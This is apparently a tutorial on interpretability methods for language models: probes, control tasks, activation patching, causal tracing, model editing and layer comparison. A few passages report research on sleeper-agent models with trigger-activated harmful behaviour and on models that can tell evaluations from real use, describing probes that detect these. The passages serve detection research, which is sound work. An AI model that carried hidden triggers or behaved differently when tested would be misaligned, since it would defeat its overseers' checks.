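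The expected layer depends on the mix of examples in the dataset. Suppose a model resolves easy cases at layer 2 and hard ones at layer 12. The expected layer is 4 if easy cases make up 80% of the improvement, and 10 if they make up 20%. The order of two tasks could therefore change only because one dataset has more easy cases.

The order also held only on average, not in every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a city. Probes on later layers labelled it as an organisation, meaning the sports team, but only after its semantic role was clear, even though entity type is supposedly simpler to determine.

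Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and concluded that it did not conclusively support a separation of surface features, syntax and meaning by layer. Their probe, GridLoc, also accounts for token position, random seed and training round, and it detected stronger regularities than the one with depth. Tenney and colleagues' order still seems a fair summary of what they measured, but it is weak evidence that BERT performs these steps in sequence.

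### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy came from memorising words. They turned part-of-speech labelling into a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label. If "cat" gets the label "verb", it keeps that label wherever it appears. The random labels don't reflect grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

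They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018 that has word embeddings and two recurrent layers instead of transformer layers. These are the results for the first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

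The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Shrinking it to 10 units barely lowered its score on the real task. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights could also improve selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular precaution at the time, but it often didn't improve selectivity.

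Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have relied on it there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word only one label, whereas in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the classifier with a prompt and found that this probe scored 74.48% on a control task. That made it the least selective probe tested by that measure, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.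 Part of the difficulty is that activations contain word identity, so a high control score isn't entirely due to the probe.

A control task works best if it targets the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which kept position predictive but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

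### Description length

Probes on two layers can reach the same accuracy even when the property is much easier to learn from one layer than the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference in bits. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so a label that the probe predicts confidently and correctly takes few bits.

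In the online version, Alice sends the first few labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain. With $n$ examples, $K$ possible labels and block boundaries $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$, the total cost is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2P_{\theta_i}(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}})$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two possible values, and the first 100 cost one bit each. At layer A, a probe trained on these 100 already gives the right label 90% probability, so the other 900 cost 0.15 bits each and the total is 237 bits. At layer B, the probe keeps guessing at 50% until it has seen 500 labels, then does equally well. Its total is 576 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the property is easier to learn from layer A.

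Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe. On ELMo's embeddings, it scored 96.3% on the random labels and 93.7% on the real ones. The online code took 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was also higher on the random labels in 8 of 10 probe settings, but their description length was never shorter. A second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results.

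Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently for parts of speech. The first layer has the shorter description length, at 96 kilobits compared with 115 for the second, but the second has higher selectivity. These results are compatible because selectivity rises when a layer makes word identity harder to recover, even if parts of speech are no easier to recover.

### Baselines, and a 95% that shrinks

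Each of these comparisons rules out a different explanation for a high score:

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | Unequal label frequencies | Every other shortcut |
| Control task | A probe that memorises labels word by word | Shortcuts such as length or topic |
| Description length | A score that takes a great deal of data or a complicated probe | Shortcuts that are easy to learn |
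| Untrained model | Information that the architecture passes along without any learning | Whether the trained model uses the property |
| Input embeddings alone | Labels that individual words give away | Clues from combinations of words |
| Length, punctuation and word counts | Labels that the surface of the text gives away | Subtler correlated properties |
| New templates or domains | Patterns specific to one dataset | Shortcuts common to all the datasets |

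The embedding baseline can be misleading when the probe reads only the last token. If every text ends in a full stop, the embedding at that position is identical for all of them, so the baseline scores no better than guessing and every later layer looks good by comparison. A fairer baseline averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the text.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a demanding version of the surface baseline for one of its tests about morality. The probe must beat a classifier that uses only weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) adds two checks at every layer of several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. One trains probes with random labels, and the other replaces the activations with random vectors.

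A result from Voita and Titov shows how much the baselines can matter. They gave a nonlinear probe the activations for a name such as "Wind Cave" and trained it to choose among 18 types of entity, in this case a location. On ELMo's first layer, it was 95.0% accurate:

| Baseline | Accuracy | Margin left for the trained layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing evenly among 18 types | 5.6% | 89.4 points |
| ELMo's word embeddings alone | 92.3% | 2.7 points |
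| Same embeddings, with random weights in the layers above | 93.5% | 1.5 points |

Most of the 95% accuracy comes from the words in the name, and some of the rest comes from mixing in neighbouring words, which random weights can also do. Training adds only the last 1.5 points, or about 190 of the 12,586 test entities. That difference is too large to be sampling error, and it means that a probe on the trained layer makes about 23% fewer errors than one on the random layer. Description length falls by a similar proportion, from 35 to 27 kilobits.

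### Misreading peaks and plateaus

Probe accuracy normally plateaus across layers in a model with a residual stream. Suppose layer 8 adds a vector that marks the past tense and no later layer cancels it. Accuracy jumps at layer 8 and stays high through the last layer, even if no later layer uses that information. Training probes on the output of each attention or MLP block, instead of on the running total, can help show which layers add the information.

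A small peak may only reflect the choice of random seed. In Voita and Titov's experiment, ELMo's first layer scored 97.48% and its second 97.31% with one seed. With another seed, the second layer scored higher, with 97.48% against the first layer's 97.38%. Scores may also decline after a peak even if the model still represents the property, because later layers may have added unrelated information in overlapping directions. This makes the property harder for a probe to learn from limited data.

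The layer at which a property is said to appear depends on the accuracy threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* defines the onset as the first layer with at least 60% accuracy. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which probes for carries and digits during addition, looks for accuracy at or near 100%. If a curve reaches 60% at layer 3 and 99% at layer 20, the two definitions place the onset 17 layers apart.

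Linear probes can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose two coordinates are each 0 or 1, and the property holds when exactly one of them is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting logistic regression gives every case a probability of 50%. No linear boundary can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, while a small nonlinear probe can reach 100% accuracy. If a later layer encodes the property along a single direction, the linear probe's accuracy jumps to 100% there, even though the earlier layer already contained the information.

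Alain and Bengio use a result from information theory to show that a layer can't add information about the input if it computes its output only from the previous layer's output. So if probes score better on later layers, the information there must be in a form they can use more easily. In a language model, this limit applies to all the token positions together, but the activation at one position can gain information because attention brings it in from others.

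Finally, a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for this by removing the information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. For a probe with direction $w$, the simplest removal is

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

which leaves $\tilde h$ with no component along $w$. One removal is often not enough. If two groups are at (1, 2) and (−1, −2), a probe along (1, 0) separates them perfectly, but removing that direction leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), which a new probe can also separate. The method therefore trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats the process until no linear probe works.

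*Amnesic Probing* removed properties from BERT's representations and found that high probe accuracy did not mean that BERT used a property to predict words. Barez and colleagues point out that removal can also damage other concepts, and that the behaviour can stay the same if the model has a second copy of the information. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from the removal alone. Activation patching is a complementary test that inserts the probed component from another run.

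### Results since 2025

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tried to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question was correct from its activation at the first token of the answer. They trained a classifier on every layer of six models, and its AUROC increased with depth. These are accuracies for four of the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Model | Most common label | Best layer | Model's stated confidence in its answer |
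|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 78.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 74.9% | 65.2% |

Probes trained on the best layers score between 75% and 79%, but they beat guessing by anywhere from 5 to more than 21 points. For Llama 3 8B, asking the model how confident it was worked better than probing its activations.

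The classifiers were random forests, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. They may do badly if correctness lies along a direction spread over thousands of coordinates, so the rising curve might look different with a linear probe. Standardising the activations made almost no difference because rescaling a coordinate doesn't change how a forest can split it.

In the study, classifiers trained on features from the logit and tuned lenses did about as well in early layers as in later ones. But these features included the rank and probability of the token that the model eventually produced, so an early layer's score used information from the end of the network. The score therefore isn't good evidence that the early layer already contained a signal of correctness.

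The middle layers tend to be the most informative about whether a simple statement is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier reached 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that how well a truth probe handles negated statements depends heavily on the layer, so one such accuracy figure isn't enough.

Probes for deception can be very accurate without revealing much about how a model represents it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger activates. The researchers found a direction by taking the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. This direction detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, though the examples used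 to find it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

The researchers' explanation is that activations with and without the trigger were so far apart that many directions could separate them. In 4,096 dimensions, if two groups are 200 standard deviations apart, even a random direction typically separates them by about 3 standard deviations. A detector can still be useful in that case, but its success doesn't show that the direction represents deception.

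*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that a model can tell a test from real use. It found a direction at each of 80 layers for each of six datasets, giving 480 probes. It then used a separate benchmark to choose the best layer for each dataset, and validated those six probes further. Its controls included random directions with matching statistics at the same layer, and simple rules based on prompt length and special tokens.

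*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar method to models of different sizes. Such comparisons need the same layer-selection rule for every model and a test set that wasn't used to choose the layer. Larger models usually have more layers, so one of their layers is more likely to score well by luck.

More recent results suggest that such probes transfer poorly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested how well ten probes predicted, on four benchmarks, whether a model would produce a marker associated with evaluation. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 when applied to the activation just before the model began to reason. A Jacobian lens scored 0.717 in the same study.

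Four directions found by contrasting two kinds of text had median scores close to chance, between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them scored 0.931 on a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems and would have looked like an excellent probe if tested only there, but all four scored below chance on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

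## Mapping which layers matter with activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another, which can test whether the model uses the information that a probe or lens finds. Lincroft and colleagues turned "Rome" into "Paris" with a single patch at one layer and one position. Repeating the test at every layer and position gives a heatmap of where patching changes the answer.

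### From two prompts to a heatmap

The experiment needs two prompts with different answers, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". Take the first as the clean prompt, with the answer "Paris", and the second as the corrupted prompt, with the answer "Tokyo". They must have the same number of tokens so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. This is easy with common country names, which are usually one token each, and harder with landmarks. The procedure has four steps:

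1. Run the clean prompt and save the activation at every layer and position.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the later layers run as usual, and record the new output.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and position, and colour each cell of a grid by the size of the effect.

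A common measure of the output is the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put it on a standard scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the score is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75. The patch has closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery, but scores can fall outside this range; for example, a patch that lowers the logit difference to −3 scores −0.17.

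The score is unreliable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by only 0.2, a trivial change of 0.1 gives a score of 0.5. It makes sense to keep only pairs that the model answers correctly and with a clear gap. Researchers line up positions by role, such as the last token of the subject, to average over prompts of different lengths.

### Why the heatmap has two bands

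A typical heatmap for a factual prompt has a band at the subject in the early layers and another at the last token in the late layers. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream, most of this pattern follows from the set-up. These are the scores for the two capitals, for any model that answers both prompts correctly:

| Position | At the embedding | In between | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
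| "The", "capital", "of" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "France" | 1 | Falls at some depth | 0 |
| "is" | 0 | Rises at some depth | 1 |

The first three tokens come before the point where the prompts differ, so their activations are identical in both runs and copying them has no effect. Copying the embedding of "France" turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Copying the activation at that position after the last layer has no effect, because no attention step remains to carry information from there to "is". At "is", copying the embedding has no effect because it is the same in both runs. Copying the activation after the last layer reproduces the clean run's prediction, because that activation fully determines the logits.

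The two bands alone are therefore weak evidence that the model works in two stages. The heatmap shows the depth at which the effect moves from one position to the other, and whether it moves within a few layers or over many. In a longer prompt, it can also show whether the information passes through an intermediate position.

Patching the whole residual stream can't show which layer produced the information that matters. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of clean processing in all the layers before it. A high score at layer 20 might come entirely from something layer 5 added. Patching only the output of one layer's attention or MLP block helps narrow down the source. Path patching is finer still. It lets the copied output reach only one chosen later component, which helps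 distinguish a direct influence from one that passes through another component. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream, then moving to these finer patches.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

The best-known heatmaps of this kind come from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of using a second prompt.

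The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one clean activation at the last subject token, at layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 points, almost half of what the noise had removed. Meng and colleagues found the late band at the last token unsurprising, but the early band was new. The early band is not quite as inevitable here as in the example of the two capitals, because the noise affects every subject token and there are usually several. Restoring the embedding of "le", the end of "Needle", brings back little of the name, so the effect can grow only after attention has gathered the rest of the name at that position.

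They then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. In another test, they restored an activation but kept the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. This removed the effect of restoring activations in the lowest layers but hardly changed it in higher layers. These results fit their hypothesis that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and attention later copies the result to the last token.

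Later studies have found that the most important token position varies less than the most important layer. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the last subject token again had the strongest effects in GPT-J, but different forms of a rule, such as a formula and a description, depended on different layers. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 prompts in three kinds of model before and after instruction tuning, and the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14.

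The layer identified for a single fact can change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. A heatmap for one prompt is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact in general.

### How the choices change the picture

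**Restoring or destroying.** The procedure above copies clean activations into the corrupted run, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can find different components. Suppose a later component C depends on two earlier ones, A and B:

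| How C works | Restore A only | Destroy A only |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs only one of them | Behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works |

In one made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. On a corrupted prompt, restoring only the head's output does nothing because the embedding of "Peace" is still wrong, but restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover "Prize". On the original prompt, corrupting either output breaks the behaviour. A heatmap made by restoring outputs would show only the neuron, so it is usually worth patching in both directions.

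Patching finds only components that handle the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that a corrupted prompt in Italian would show where the model represents the language, and "The Louvre is in" would show where it handles the landmark. Replacing "the city of" with "the country of" would show where it selects which fact to recall. If both prompts ask for a capital, the components that recognise a question about capitals won't appear in the heatmap.

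Zhang and Nanda made 145 pairs of factual prompts and compared corrupting the subject with noise to replacing it with another subject. They patched GPT-2 XL's MLPs at the last subject token in windows of five layers. The patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

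Noise may create activations that never occur in normal use. Evidence for this comes from GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy a name to the output, and on normal prompts they gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping names preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged, but with noise the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers then recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

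Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever a suitable replacement with the same number of tokens exists, though they don't conclude that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak. Heimersheim and Nanda add that results can depend heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model may still give the right answer.

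A heatmap of probabilities can show a sudden jump where the logit difference rises steadily, because the effect of a logit increase on a token's probability depends on where that probability starts. Adding 2 to the logit can raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 30% to 76%. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from GPT-2 medium in which a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 becomes a steep jump in probability, which a reader could easily mistake for a boundary between stages.

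Measuring effects by probability can also exaggerate the importance of a position. With swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Probability can also obscure components that work against the right answer. In the IOI test, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03, and the probability measure failed to detect one of two heads known to have a negative effect.

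Both papers recommend the logit difference, but it can give a positive score to a patch that merely damages the model. In the example with a clean value of 4 and a corrupted value of −2, such a patch might leave "Paris" and "Tokyo" with equal logits. The difference would then be 0 and the score 0.33, even though the patch restored no information about France. Plotting the two logits separately makes this visible.

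Meng and colleagues restored a window of several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may have a combined effect that none has alone, or the window may keep corrupted information from entering between them. Windows also make it harder to tell which layer matters. If only one does, every ten-layer window that contains it will have a high score, and the heatmap will show a band ten layers wide. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first.

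### Backup components and interactions

Some components become active only when others are disabled. In the IOI task, disabling a name mover activates a backup head that partly compensates for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier finding that such backups make up for about 0.7 of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 1 to the logit difference, destroying its output would lower the difference by only 0.3, and the head would look less than a third as important as it is in the resulting heatmap. A pale cell in a heatmap made by destroying activations is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use that component.

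Patching one component at a time also can't show whether effects add up. Suppose the logit difference is 4, and patching component B alone lowers it to 3.5. Patching an earlier component A while holding B at its clean output lowers it to 2. If B's effect of −0.5 still applies after A has changed, patching both should give 1.5. If the result is 0.5 instead, the two components interact, and the size of the interaction is

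$$0.5 - 2 - 3.5 + 4 = -1$$

An ordinary patch of A doesn't provide the numbers for this calculation, because B then recalculates its output from the changed A. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examined how much such experiments can miss. They ran 185 tests on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, and calculated how visible one plausible kind of interaction would have been, measured by its mean squared effect. In 171 tests, it would have been more than ten times as visible if both outputs had changed together.

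They also measured the interaction directly for pairs of heads in the IOI task. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size. The largest change in each run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction, although a comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. The effects of these heads are nearly additive, at least when the experimenter fixes what the name mover writes. A model fitted to ordinary patches failed to predict the interaction, with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction. Anyone who wants to reuse a measured effect after changing something else in the model has to run the extra patches.

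### Attribution patching

A sentence of 12 tokens in a 32-layer model has 384 cells, and each needs its own run. Patching every attention head separately takes many times more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx \big(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupted}}\big)\cdot \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}}{\partial h}$$

The gradient, taken from the corrupted run, measures how much the logit difference would change for a tiny change in each coordinate of the activation. The whole heatmap needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) describe the method as a linear approximation, which assumes the effect keeps growing at its initial rate.

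Attribution patching's linear approximation fails if a later part of the model has a threshold. Suppose a neuron's output is $\max(0, s-1)$. A patch that raises $s$ from 0 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 2, but the gradient at $s = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching misses the neuron's contribution. The approximation should be more accurate for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, than for replacing a whole residual stream. Repeating the highest-scoring cells with real patches catches false positives. Finding missed effects also requires real patches on a random sample of the low-scoring cells.

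### The dispute over tracing and editing

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by editing the model. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the weights of one MLP so that, for example, the model outputs Paris as the Space Needle's location. It worked very well in the layers that tracing had suggested, which seemed to confirm that those layers stored the facts.

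*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the facts with the strongest tracing effect at a layer were also the easiest to edit there, using 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

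Part of the reason may be that ROME's success varied too little to leave much to explain, averaging above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, for which the choice of layer explained less. Tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. They helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy subjects as causal tracing.

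They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute. Tracing would then correctly show where a fact is present during a run without showing where an edit would work.

Guo and colleagues found that, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, editing components chosen by tracing their effect on the output was often no better than updating the whole model. They got better results by editing MLPs chosen for their role in looking up facts. For facts about athletes, these MLPs were in the layers where a probe for the athlete's sport quickly became accurate. To test how thorough the edits were, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. For the other half, the models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Where to edit therefore seems to matter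 more for removing a fact than for changing one answer.

Some later results look more favourable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and found that the correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and positions with stronger tracing effects. These studies compare averages for different layers, whereas the low correlations in GPT-J come from comparing facts within one layer, so both sets of results can be right. Tracing may identify a reasonable range of layers for a model but add little information about any particular fact.

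The work of Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, fits this view. One fixed layer per model usually did almost as well as the best layer for each fact. Tracing was better than choosing a layer at random, but often missed the best one. On a dataset called WikiBio, these were the success rates for GPT-2 XL:

| How the layer was chosen | Successful edits |
|---|---|
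| Best layer for each fact, with hindsight | 89.0% |
| Best single layer for the dataset, with hindsight | 82.6% |
| Gradients for the old and new answers | 74.8% |
| Causal tracing | 68.9% |

The opposite inference, that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located, is also unsafe. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished truthful from false answers. Adding a simple direction to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads worked much less well. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

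Then they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The random heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning the model. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each matched the full result when edited alone, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. A successful edit shows that the behaviour can be controlled from a location, but not that the model normally controls it from there.

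### Testing a cluster direction

Similarly, a visible cluster doesn't show that the model uses the distinction. In the exercise with puns, suppose puns and other sentences separate clearly at layer 15, including on held-out texts. To test whether the model uses this separation, you can follow each sentence with "Is this a joke?" and measure the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". You can then move the layer 15 activations of ordinary sentences towards those of the puns and see whether the difference changes.

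Let $u$ be the direction from the other sentences' average to the puns' average, scaled to length 1 and found on separate texts. The intervention is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,u$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along $u$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Wang and Veitch describe this scaling for individual heads, and it works the same way in the residual stream. If the model uses the direction, larger values of $\alpha$ should make "Yes" more likely, and negative values should make puns look less like jokes.

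A large $\alpha$ can push activations beyond anything the model normally produces. A gentler version replaces only the amount of $u$ in the activation with the average for the other group. If an ordinary sentence has 1 unit of $u$ and puns average 5, this means adding $4u$. Related tests swap concepts with the Jacobian lens or remove a probe's direction.

The basic control is to add random directions of the same length as the pun direction. If the pun direction has a larger effect than all 99 random ones, the p-value is 0.01. This control is weak because, in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with any particular direction, so adding it hardly moves the activation along anything the model uses. A stricter control uses directions along which real activations vary, such as the difference between two randomly chosen activations, or between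 the average activations for long and short sentences, rescaled to the same length.

Another useful check is to ask an unrelated question, such as "Is this sentence in French?" If the pun direction makes "Yes" more likely there too, it may raise the probability of that word whatever the question.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway. For example, suppose the first of two coordinates is 1 for puns and −1 for other sentences, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate affects the answer, but is 0 for all ordinary text. The activations are therefore (1, 0) for puns and (−1, 0) for other sentences.

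Suppose we patch an ordinary sentence along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, replacing its component with the one from a pun. The activation moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes because the second coordinate is now 1, so the model appears to represent humour along this diagonal. Copying the pun's whole activation would instead give (1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at 0 and doesn't change the answer. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole activation from a matched prompt doesn't, the direction is probably activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues argue that such patches need additional evidence, though they don't reject them.

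Changing an activation along a direction at layer 15 may have no effect because attention has already copied the relevant information to later positions. Researchers should therefore repeat the intervention at earlier layers and at those later positions before concluding that the model doesn't use the difference between the clusters.

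## Deciding where one stage of processing ends and the next begins

A boundary between stages should appear as a change concentrated in a few layers. Researchers look for boundaries by comparing every pair of layers in a heatmap, plotting the dimension or entropy of the activations across layers, and deleting or swapping layers. Each method can produce an apparent boundary even when the model's representations change gradually from layer to layer.

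### Comparing layers with CKA

Two layers may encode the same information in different coordinates, so comparing their vectors directly can mislead. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, instead compares how the two layers arrange the same texts. The first step is to subtract each layer's average activation and calculate the dot product of every pair of texts within each layer. This gives two tables, $K$ and $L$, and CKA is the cosine between them:

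$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a whole layer or multiplying it by a constant doesn't affect it. Here are four texts at three imaginary layers:

| Text | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, about France | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| English, about Japan | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Chinese, about France | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
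| Chinese, about Japan | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

Layer A separates the languages, layer B separates the countries and layer C separates both. The tables for A and B have the same sign in eight of their 16 entries and opposite signs in the other eight, so their CKA is 0. Layer C has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the other two layers.

A CKA heatmap has the layers along both axes, and a stage should appear as a bright square on the diagonal. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) found such block-like patterns in several models, including GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. They interpreted the blocks as runs of layers that share a type of computation.

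### Bright blocks without stages

Neighbouring layers look alike because each one adds an update to what is already in the residual stream. Suppose every layer adds an independent random step of the same typical length to each text's activation. With enough texts, the CKA between layer $a$ and a later layer $b$ is then $a/b$. It is 0.5 for layers 4 and 8, and 0.88 for layers 28 and 32. The heatmap would have a large bright area in the late layers and a much smaller one in the early layers, although every layer does the same thing.

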